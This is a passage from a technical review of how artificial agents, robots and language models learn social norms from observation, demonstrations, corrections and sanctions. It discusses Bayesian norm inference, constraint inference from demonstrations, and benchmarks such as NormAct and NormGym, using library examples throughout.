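To find P(a | h, N), the learner imagines planning in the other agent's place. It estimates the total reward Q that would follow from each available action, with a deduction for violations, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. The agent is then more likely to choose better actions but can still make mistakes.

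In this model, giving something up is stronger evidence than merely staying away. Take an agent that can either step onto a square or do something else worth nothing. In the experiments, a violation costs 1 and an apple is worth 1. Ignoring small costs and later rewards, the probabilities are:

| | Stays away if there is no ban | Stays away if there is a ban | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
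| Empty square | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Square with an apple | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.86 |

In the experiments, every norm started with a probability of 0.05, and the learner adopted a norm once its probability reached 0.95. Reaching that threshold would take about sixteen avoided empty squares or ten uneaten apples.

Because 68 candidates form too many sets to track, the learner uses the shortcut described earlier, a mean-field approximation that updates each norm as if it were the only one:

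$$\tilde P(\nu\mid h,a)\;\propto\; P(a\mid h,\nu\text{ alone})\,\tilde P(\nu\mid h)$$

### Fast learning and too many norms

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, without seeing any sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learning needs without a model of the world. However, their learner had a large advantage because it already knew how the world works, what the others find rewarding and which 68 norms to consider.

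The learner never became sure that farmers must pay the cleaners, and its average confidence in that norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. A farmer has to run after a cleaner to hand over the apples and often fails to catch up. The learner took these failures as evidence against the duty. In the same way, a library visitor who saw many books returned late could conclude that no rule required returning them on time, even if the real reason was that the return desk was usually closed.

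The learner also adopted many norms that nobody held. In this experiment, precision is the share of adopted norms that are among the true ones, and recall is the share of true norms that the learner adopted. Low precision therefore means that the learner adopted too many norms, whereas in the graph experiments it meant that the learner broke the norms.

| Steps observed | Precision, recall with one true norm | Precision, recall with five true norms |
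|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.15, 0.09 | 0.47, 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.08, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.06, 0.54 | 0.34, 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.06, 0.57 | 0.32, 0.83 |

The last row implies that a learner with five true norms to find ended up with about thirteen, roughly nine of them false. More observation led it to find more true norms but also more false ones.

Some of the false norms came from the environment. The agents kept the river clean enough that it never became very dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of it is polluted. Other false norms overlapped with true ones, as we would expect from the mean-field approximation. The candidate list has seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% pollution, and the 30% version implies the other six. An agent that adopts all seven behaves the same as one that adopts only the 30% version, yet this measure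 would count six mistakes. A behavioural measure like the one in the graph experiments would distinguish these harmless extras from the ban on moving, which could keep a robot from moving when cleaning is most needed.

### Norms that die out and norms from nowhere

Another experiment tested whether norms survive when the population changes. Six agents, two in each of three roles, lived for a fixed number of steps. When one died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced it. Agents passed down a prohibition on taking apples where few were left, even when they lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps.

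Everyone had to follow the prohibition, so a newcomer could learn it from five others, but it could learn a duty specific to its role only from the one other agent in that role. The agents also chose at random which norms to follow, with probabilities proportional to their beliefs, and chose again every ten steps. If a duty took 30 steps to fulfil, an agent that was 80% sure of it would keep it through all three choices only about half the time. When that agent gave up partway, the newcomer saw no compliance and believed in the duty even less.

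In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms at all. They tried out norms at random, watched one another and ended up agreeing on several, without any sanctions. One of these was useful, a duty for one role to clean the river. Others had no function, such as a ban on moving while facing east. (The paper says that this ban emerged in "0.46%" of runs, but with 13 runs that must mean six of them.)

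The agents converge because each assumes that the others already know the norms. If one agent avoids moving east as an experiment, a second takes this as compliance with a known norm and starts to comply too. The first sees this and becomes surer of its own guess. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan present this as a way for norms to emerge, and it may be useful for a group of machines that need a shared convention but not a particular one. In a human library it would be a fault, because three new robots could convince one another of a rule that no librarian has heard of. They could avoid this by ignoring the behaviour of other learners, or at least of those that might be copying them.

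### Unknown goals and uninformed people

The odds in the room example depend on the learner knowing where people are going. If half the visitors are heading for an exit that can't be reached through the room, and the learner can't tell which half, it has to average over both goals. The likelihood ratio for avoiding the room is then (0.5 × 0.925 + 0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1.5 instead of 3.7. A learner that wrongly assumed everyone was heading for the printer would become sure of the norm far too quickly.

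People's preferences among routes also matter. The formula can represent them by weighting each route, but the experiments weighted all routes equally. In the room example, a learner that assumes equal weights will infer a ban that doesn't exist if more than about 75% of people avoid the room for their own reasons, such as a draught. If the learner instead put 90% of the weight on avoiding the room, each avoidance would have a ratio of only 1.1.

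Recent work on inferring goals could help agents learn norms, though it has not been about norms. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a person's goal and beliefs together, based on how probable the observed actions would be under each combination. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) finds that models of how people interpret everyday interactions need to represent the relationship between the people involved, as well as their goals and costs. A learner that ignored relationships could see a man saving a seat for his wife and wrongly infer that he was following a rule about seats.

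Treating beliefs separately from goals would also let a learner drop the assumption that everyone it watches knows the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan admit that this assumption may be wrong, but keep it because it saves the learner from working out what everybody else believes. If half the visitors had never heard of the rule about the room, and the learner couldn't tell who they were, the effect would be the same as lowering the compliance rate from 90% to 45%. An entry that drew no sanction would then multiply the odds by 0.11 instead of 0.02. A learner that can recognise newcomers does better to give their actions less weight than those of regulars. Cranefield and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2016, measuring how trustworthy each person is, but left it for future work.

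### Norms outside the list

Norms are scored one at a time because there are too many combinations to score. The 1,932 candidates form nearly 1.9 million pairs and 1.2 billion sets of three. Murali and colleagues suggest scoring the norms separately first, then combining only the most likely ones into sets. This seems the most practical solution, though they note that it would need a more complex model of how probable each observation is. The 2021 grammar already combines norms on a small scale, since it scores an obligation and its exception together.

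A learner cannot find the true norm, however much it computes, if that norm is not among its candidates. Suppose that only staff may enter the room, but the learner considers only "never enter", for everyone. On average, each reader multiplies the odds of that norm by about 3.6, and each member of staff, to whom the ban doesn't apply, by about 0.08. The learner will therefore become ever surer that nobody may enter if staff make up less than a third of the people it sees, and that anyone may enter if they make up more. It cannot detect either error from the odds, which only compare the norm with having no norm. It could notice the problem by checking its predictions, because under "never enter" people should sanction 80% of entries, but nearly all entries by staff go unsanctioned.

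A grammar makes such gaps less likely, but someone still has to include roles in it. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the newcomer gets no list of candidate norms and states its beliefs in ordinary English. However, the language models tested there learned mostly from sanctions against themselves and hardly at all from others' compliance.

Researchers have found it harder to give up the assumption that norms are shared. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps it and adds a step that adjusts the belief in each norm according to how well the norm seems to work. That may suit a hospital that wants good norms, but it confuses whether a norm exists with whether it does any good. A learner that lowered its belief in a pointless dress code would be more likely to break it, even though the dress code still exists. In 2026, Alcaraz's list of research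 questions still included how to distinguish one person's norms from those of a society.

He also asks whether a learner can adapt to drifting norms without starting again. Bayesian odds, like Dempster's rule, respond slowly to such a change. If the library lifted the ban on the room after the learner had watched 100 visitors, the learner would need to watch about 50 more to return to even odds. After 1,000 visitors, it would need about 500 more. Giving old observations less weight over time would shorten this delay, but the learner would never become quite as sure of a norm that has not changed.

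## Learning prohibitions and temporal rules from demonstrations

A library that wants a robot to fetch books could record its staff doing the job for a week, then have the robot work out which rules they followed. Researchers call these recordings demonstrations, and each is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. The recordings usually contain no sanctions, and most methods assume the people in them know the rules and never break them.

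### Rewards or rules

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour worthwhile. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the common maximum-entropy version. The learner describes each trajectory ξ by features φ(ξ), such as its length and how often it crosses the reading room, and gives each feature a weight. With w for the list of weights, the probability of a trajectory is

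$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1. The learner adjusts the weights until the trajectories it expects have the same average features as the recorded ones. If the staff cross the reading room less often than it expects, it lowers the weight on crossing.

In a reward function, a rule against crossing the reading room becomes a negative weight, alongside the weights for distance and stairs. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, prefer explicit rules because people find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and because a reward function may be unable to represent goals with complicated timing. A librarian can read "never take a trolley through the reading room" and add an exception for evenings. A program can also check that rule for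 conflicts with other rules, which it can hardly do with a weight of −2.3.

The point about timing applies only to rewards that depend on the current state and action. Whether someone ought to return a book depends on whether they borrowed it, but a designer can store that fact in the state. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) does this by turning each norm into a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far. Once the agent's state includes the automaton's state, the agent can minimise the penalty for violations as it would any other penalty.

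Rules and rewards also carry over to new situations differently. In an example adapted from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a shortcut through the reading room has a reward of 10 and the corridor has a reward of 9, yet everyone takes the corridor. A ban on crossing the room explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shortcut's reward to 8.5. If the corridor later becomes crowded and its reward drops to 8, an agent that learned the ban still takes the corridor, while an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortcut.

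The ban works better during an exam in the reading room, but the penalty works better when the corridor is full of smoke, because it lets the agent weigh the rule against more important concerns. Kasenberg combines the two by giving each explicit norm a weight. His algorithm searches for the weights under which an agent that minimised its weighted violations would behave most like the people in the recordings. The norms stay readable and the agent can make trade-offs, but someone has to supply the norms first.

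### Rules that random behaviour would break

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method of 2017 finds the norms themselves. It writes them in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to propositional logic:

- **Xp:** p holds at the next step.
- **Gp:** p holds now and at every later step.
- **Fp:** p holds now or at some later step.
- **p U q:** p holds until q does.

A ban on talking is G¬talk, and G(borrow → F return) requires people to return every book eventually.

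The search has two objectives. One is to find a formula that the observed behaviour violates less than random behaviour would. The violation cost of a trajectory τ is the smallest number of steps that one would have to delete to make the formula φ true of the rest, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N:\ \tau\setminus N\,\models\,\phi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t$$

Here N is the set of deleted steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The search minimises two objectives: the observed cost minus the expected cost of an agent that picks its actions at random, and the number of symbols in the formula.

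Suppose a visitor talks at one step out of ten, and a random agent would talk at five. Ignoring the discount, "never talk" scores 1 − 5 = −4. "Talk or do not talk" scores 0, because nobody can violate it. The objective of keeping formulas short makes the search less likely to add clauses that fit accidents in the recordings.

A longer formula may fit better, so the search returns every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best formulas in a population. They ran the search 20 times in each of two simulated worlds and considered only formulas that begin with G.

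In one world, the rule is to be in a good state at all times, but an attempt to reach that state succeeds only 1% of the time. The demonstrator tried at every step of three short recordings and succeeded once. When the search scored formulas by the states that occurred, it found the correct rule in only 2 of 20 runs and returned an unsatisfiable formula in the other 18. When it scored them by the actions the demonstrator chose, it found the correct rule in all 20. A norm learner also needs to distinguish the actions a demonstrator chooses from their results. For example, a librarian who keeps phoning a borrower and never gets through is doing her duty, even though the recordings contain no conversation.

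The other world contains a robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but the search never returned that formula. Every run instead returned "the room is always clean" and "at every moment, the room will be clean now or later". The room is never clean in the recordings, so the robot violates the first formula at every step. That formula still scores well because the robot gets closer to a clean room than a random agent would.

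Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these formulas may describe the behaviour better than the actual rule does. But the formulas describe the robot's goal, and a comparison with random behaviour cannot distinguish goals from norms, because any agent with a goal behaves differently from a random one.

The method is also slow. The vacuum cleaner's world has only 77 states and five actions, but the action-based version took about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that inverse reinforcement learning could easily handle both examples and would probably be faster. They suggest that the learner could set the demonstrator new tasks instead of only watching. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explores a related idea, learning temporal rules by asking questions that distinguish between candidate rules.

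### The route nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a better baseline than random behaviour. They assume that the learner already knows the reward, and so knows roughly what people would do if nothing were forbidden. It then looks for the constraints, meaning banned states, actions or features, that make the demonstrations most probable. A trajectory that respects the set of constraints C has the probability

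$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories. A trajectory that breaks a constraint has a probability of zero. Adding a ban makes Z(C) smaller, so every trajectory that is still permitted becomes more probable. If the banned trajectories had a share p of the probability, the ban makes N compliant demonstrations (1/(1 − p))^N times as probable.

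Suppose ten people walk from the library's front door to the printer, and all take the corridor, although without a ban 30% would be expected to go through the reading room. The ten demonstrations are then (1/0.7)^10, or about 35, times as probable if the reading-room route is banned as if it is allowed. If that route were a pointless detour that only 1% would take, the factor would be 1.1, and the learner would have little reason to infer a ban. Oren and Meneguzzi's method, by contrast, counts every rejected alternative equally.

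If an eleventh person cuts through the reading room, the probability of the demonstrations under the ban drops to zero, however many people took the corridor. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method cannot learn a constraint unless every demonstration respects it. The formula that Cranefield and colleagues use for paths avoids this problem by allowing for people who ignore the norm. If 10% of people ignore it, each trip down the corridor multiplies the odds of the ban by 0.1 + 0.9/0.7, or about 1.39, and ten trips multiply them by 26. The eleventh person reduces this factor to 2.6, which still slightly favours the ban.

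The factor of 35 also depends on the reward the learner assumes. With only these two routes, 30% of people would cross the reading room if its reward were 0.85 lower than the corridor's, because e^−0.85 is about 0.43 and 0.43/1.43 is 0.3. If people were three times as sensitive to that difference, only 7% would cross, and the factor would be about 2. If the learner did not know the reward at all, it could suppose that people just dislike the reading room, making its reward 3 lower than the corridor's. The ten trips would then have a probability of 0.62, against 1 under the ban, so the factor would be only 1.6.

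A learner that could ban any combination of states and actions would ban everything missing from the demonstrations, since that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. They prove that the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

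In a simulated grid, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because hardly anyone would have wanted to move that way. For the same reason, it will miss real norms against acts that nobody wants to perform.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. For a norm, the equivalent of the obstacle-free recordings would be recordings of the same people where the norm does not apply, which are much harder to get. The volunteers were avoiding a physical object, so the test provides no evidence that the method can find a social rule.

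### Constraints in a neural network

Checking each state and action separately is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate whether each action is permitted in each state. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a simulated agent to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraints.
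2. Compare its trajectories with the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network to permit what the demonstrators do and forbid what only the agent does.

A penalty discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary. In the main tests, two simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but were not allowed to cross a line behind them. Agents trained with the method performed as well as the demonstrators, as did agents trained with a variant of a well-known imitation method.

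The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints from one of these robots, which had four legs, to a different robot and to a copy with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from their method let the new robots perform at the demonstrators' level. The other methods' constraints forbade so much that the robots could not do their tasks properly. This supports the claim that constraints can carry over to new agents, at least when the boundary is in the same place for every agent. But a neural network is no easier to read or correct than a reward function, so this version loses the main advantage of explicit rules.

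### Relaxing the assumptions

Liu and colleagues describe methods that drop one or more of these assumptions. Some replace the ban with a soft constraint, which limits the average cost of a person's behaviour. If crossing the reading room costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, people may cross on one trip in ten. Soft constraints suit noisy sensors and actions with uncertain outcomes, but they are a poor model of norms that people sometimes break. A ban on crossing still forbids every crossing even if people break it on 10% of trips, but a robot that learned the soft constraint could cross on a tenth of its trips and still satisfy the constraint.

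Other methods learn the reward and the constraints together. Infinitely many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods need further assumptions. In one method, the designer chooses the features that matter for the task, and the learner attributes any behaviour those features cannot explain to constraints. If the designer forgot that people dislike draughts, the learner could infer that a draughty corridor is forbidden because people avoid it.

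The problem is easier when demonstrators have different goals but all follow the same rules. One method uses this to avoid the need for rewards. It accepts only mixtures of what the demonstrators did and treats all other behaviour as unsafe, so a robot that had watched staff shelve and lend books would refuse to mend the printer. Another method handles demonstrators with different constraints by first sorting them into groups. This could help in the earlier example, where a rule that only staff may enter a room misled the learner.

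Even with a known reward, several sets of constraints may explain the demonstrations equally well. The usual solution is to prefer the smallest set, though a community's norms may well cover more. Bayesian methods keep a probability for each possible set. A related method lets the designer choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It can also indicate when the learner has enough demonstrations. Erring towards strictness makes sense for a robot near a cliff, but it would keep a library robot out of rooms it is allowed to enter.

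### What a learned constraint lacks

Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car in a simulation that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a real road, a speed limit may rule out anything above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out rapid acceleration. Their method treats both as constraints, and more recordings would not help it distinguish them, because law-abiding drivers of this car never exceed the limit or accelerate rapidly. Anwar and colleagues imagine an expert who avoids a bridge because there is a lion on it. The learner infers that it must avoid the bridge but does not learn why.

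Learning constraints from demonstrations is enough to keep a robot safe, but the reason for each constraint matters when circumstances change. A driver taking someone to hospital may have good grounds to break the speed limit, but still can't go faster than the engine allows. If people avoid a bridge because there is a lion on it, anyone may cross once the lion leaves. A learner that stored all three limits only as constraints would have no basis for treating them differently.

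A hard constraint also makes violations impossible instead of wrong. Scobee and Sastry remove banned actions from the available ones and treat as invalid any trajectory that reaches a state with no permitted action. Their method therefore cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot that ended up in the reading room with a trolley would get no instruction to leave quietly.

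Temporal logic can at least express things that someone has to do, such as returning a book. But Kasenberg acknowledges that it has no deontic operators and so cannot support complex reasoning about duties. The formula G¬talk means that nobody ever talks, not that nobody should. It becomes a norm only because the agent counts violations and tries to avoid them. Neither approach can represent a strong permission, because both allow whatever they do not rule out.

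Recorded demonstrations show at most that people follow a rule, not that they demand it of one another, so it is safest to treat a learned constraint as a hypothesis that a norm exists. The learner can test this hypothesis by watching whether people sanction violations or, more quickly, by asking someone.

### A robot that learns from corrections

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a robot that learns explicit prohibitions from what people tell it. It clears objects from a table under rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning it must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. If a person stops it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", it learns that the object belongs to the speaker and that it may not throw away this object or the speaker's things in general.

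When someone forbids an action on an object, the robot looks for a rule that covers this case but few of the cases it knows to be allowed. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule. The robot may also narrow a rule that a person states, but it never widens one, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, but almost never means everybody's stuff.

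A correction can show that the robot is wrong about a rule or about a fact. If the robot knows that it must not throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it can infer by Bayes' rule that the cup probably belongs to someone. But the person may instead be enforcing a rule the robot doesn't know, one unrelated to ownership. Tan and colleagues use a rough threshold to choose between these explanations. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions it has received conflict with its existing rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

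They tested the rule learning in simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules to discover. The robot was told whether each action was allowed for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. The table gives the share of permissions and prohibitions that its rules then predicted correctly:

| Blocks it was told about | Ownership known | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| all | 99.5% | 88.9% |
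| half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| a quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. The result in the bottom row is weaker than it looks, because the F1 score, which here measures how well the rules pick out forbidden actions, was only about 0.52. The rules learned from so little information were often very different from the true ones.

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and a person corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. Learning helped less when the task was to collect the blocks, reducing the average from 8.75 mistakes to 6.3.

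People can easily read and correct the rules, but the rules cover only what the robot itself must not do. They cannot express obligations or anything that depends on time, such as borrowing, and the robot treats whatever no rule forbids as permitted. It also needs someone to correct or instruct it. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to infer norms from how people treat objects and one another.

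## How well language models infer unstated norms

The learners described so far depend on a person to prepare something, such as a list of candidate norms, a grammar or a reward function. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, needs none of these. Its training text includes a great deal about how people behave, and it can express any norm in ordinary English.

A model placed in an unfamiliar library needs three abilities. It has to draw correct conclusions from norms, for example that a visitor who must sign in is also allowed to. It has to follow familiar norms that nobody mentions, such as staying out of a private office. And it has to discover local norms it could not have known beforehand, such as a rule that everyone leaves by the left-hand door. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers test them separately.

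### Drawing conclusions from norms

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models 640 short problems about obligation and permission. In each problem, which has one of 11 forms, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Another 480 problems are syllogisms in eight forms, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments. Mia is a first-year student. Therefore Mia must submit assignments." The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, all released in 2024.

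GPT-4o did best overall. It answered 84% of the obligation and permission problems correctly, and 97% after seeing one worked example of each form. On the syllogisms, it scored 78% without examples and 92% with them. The examples revealed a lot about the expected answers, since they included Ross's letter with its answer, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come from superficial pattern matching.

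This table shows how often two of the models accepted each of five inferences when given no examples. The paper's detailed results seem to swap the two rows about permissions with "or", judging by its text and the errors it prints, so this table switches them back.

| Inference | Valid in SDL | Expected answer | GPT-4o accepted | Llama 3.3 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory, so permitted | yes | yes | 57% | 82% |
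| not permitted, so not obligatory | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| may do A or B, so may do A | no | yes | 90% | 100% |
| may do A, so may do A or B | yes | no | 43% | 100% |
| must do A, so must do A or B | yes | no | 60% | 90% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, yet GPT-4o always accepted one and rejected the other almost half the time. The wording partly explains this. Some problems express permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Most people would probably reject it too, because "can choose to" suggests that the act is optional, not merely permissible.

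Llama 3.3 made a more serious mistake by accepting every instance of both inferences about permissions with "or". Together, these inferences imply that if one thing is allowed, anything is, as with the robot that may whisper and therefore may shout. The model never had to chain the two steps, so this shows only that its answers are inconsistent. But an agent that drew such inferences repeatedly could conclude that it had a permission nobody gave it.

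Asking the models to reason step by step helped with some syllogisms but did little for problems about obligation and permission. GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring "must not" from "not permitted" fell from 72% to 32%. The models also had trouble with negation. Both Llama models were told that anyone who wants to drive must have a licence and that you do not want to drive, and they wrongly concluded that you need no licence. By the same reasoning, a model that had learned that visitors must sign in would conclude that staff need not.

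Common sense influenced the answers too, although an inference's validity should depend only on its form. GPT-4o scored 94% on sensible obligation and permission problems and 72% on those that contradicted common sense, such as one that denies a duty to care for your children. All five models did best on the sensible problems. (The paper lists Phi-4 as an exception, but its detailed results show that two of the model's figures were swapped.) This influence could matter when models reason about local norms, many of which look pointless to an outsider.

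### Following familiar norms without a reminder

A robot that knows people should not enter a private room may still enter one when sent to fetch a book. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply such knowledge unprompted. Its 550 simulated scenes cover eleven everyday tasks, including crossing a road, joining a queue and using shared dishes. The model sees each scene in the first person, receives an ordinary goal and writes a plan from a fixed set of actions. The instructions do not mention the relevant norm, and the model can always reach the goal with or without breaking it.

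Taken together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. When the norm was to return shared objects or wash used dishes, none of their plans complied, though more than 60% achieved the goal. Both norms require an extra step that the user did not request, which may be why the models left it out.

A hint about the general kind of norm, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The models can therefore often comply with a norm that they fail to apply without prompting. When given the exact rule, they still broke it in more than a third of their plans, but their mistakes shifted from failing to recognise the norm towards failing to satisfy the norm and the goal together.

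Zhao and colleagues then tried several kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro:

| Help given | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| general kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| description of the relevant objects and people | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| five norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
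| hint from a small model trained on similar scenes | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The database had 150,000 entries on what people consider appropriate in different situations, but retrieving five of them hardly helped. Describing the relevant facts without stating a norm improved compliance almost as much as giving the exact rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noticing what matters in a scene is a bigger obstacle than knowing the norms. But the person who wrote the description knew which facts were relevant, and pointing out that a door has a name on it already partly explains the rule. Also, no one checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene.

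### Discovering a norm nobody could have known

A model that gives way to an elderly person may simply remember that people do this. To rule out memory, Li and colleagues filled NormGym with 50 norms that are deliberately arbitrary. They belong to four families:

- **Access (12 norms):** where one may go or sit. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- **Procedure (11 norms):** how or when one may move. For example, nobody may move on three turns in a row.
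- **Coordination (16 norms):** what shape a queue must take. For example, it must go two steps right from the counter and then straight back.
- **Allocation (11 norms):** who gets a shared resource. For example, people in orange shirts must sit in the top left of the room.

The newcomer enters a grid-based café with simulated customers. It has to reach a place, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. It earns 10 points for each of these goals and loses 20 for each violation, so breaking the norm never improves its score. A red cross marks anyone who has just violated the norm. At least one customer ignores the norm during this 200-step learning phase, so that the newcomer can see someone else sanctioned. After each step, the newcomer records its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

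The newcomer then takes its final belief into six tests, three in the same café and three in a new place such as a bank or library, and can no longer revise it. Starting points and goals are arranged so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation, because otherwise it could score well by standing still. These are the success rates in the café, with the last column giving the rate in new places:

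| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | New places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller open models succeeded at most 4% of the time. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate in the café more than doubled, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The models applied what they did learn fairly well in new places. The ranking of the top two is less certain than 150 tests per column suggest, because the three café tests for each norm depend on a single learning phase, which leaves effectively only 50 attempts at learning. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than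 Opus 5 on allocation.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate program for each norm by trial and error, for a million steps. The better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of the café tests and 2% of those in new places. These programs learned from the penalties mainly to wait, which they did on more than half of their steps.

The human score of 88% uses the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had four attempts on average. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The score shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues meant it to show, but not whether the average person does better than Opus 5.

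### Learning from one's own mistakes

GPT-5.6 Sol scored each of the models' written beliefs from 1 to 7 for how closely it matched the true norm. Human raters agreed with a sample of these scores about 70% of the time and disagreed about 14% of the time. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

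The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else violate the norm, and hardly at all after it saw people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other customers made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the belief only when it was penalized for one of its own moves.

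In NormGym every violation draws a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute belief in the norm. Even an observer who thought that half of all violations go unpunished should have cut the odds that the norm existed by a factor of about a thousand after ten such moves. The Bayesian learners described earlier get much of their evidence from this kind of behaviour. The people who took the test also said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

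How the models received the evidence may explain part of the difference. Each prompt stated in text when the newcomer had been sanctioned, but showed other people's sanctions only as red crosses in a picture. The newcomer's memory listed everyone's positions over the last ten steps but recorded only its own sanctions. A fairer comparison would report both kinds of sanction in the same form. The difference in format is unlikely to explain the 173 moves entirely, since about three occurred at every step and none of the pictures showed a cross for them.

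The models also inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, and 43% of its rules did not follow from the true norm. In one case it described the shape of the queue correctly, but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also adopted too many norms. The success rate does not reflect this fault, because an agent that obeys needless rules still succeeds if it reaches its goals in time.

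### Training on the task

Li and colleagues next tried to teach the ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. They trained one version to pick the norm from a list, another to choose a permissible action, and a third to judge whether someone else's action would violate the norm. They trained a fourth on the last two tasks together.

The original model never succeeded in the full task with the 17 unseen norms. The fourth version succeeded in 7 of 51 tests (13.7%), and no other version exceeded 4%. Training did improve the fourth version's judgments of other people's actions, which were correct 84% of the time, compared with 53% for the original model. But when it had to find a norm for itself, it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. Training a larger model might produce a different result, but Li and colleagues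 did not test this.

### Mockery and silence

Few communities explicitly mark people who break a norm. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) makes a model the newcomer in simulated group chats where the other members follow a hidden norm and react when the newcomer breaks it. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the other members. The newcomer can send a message, react to one or stay silent, and nobody tells it that there is a norm to find. In one scenario, students discuss their exam results and answer bad news with dark jokes, so a model that offers sympathy breaks the norm.

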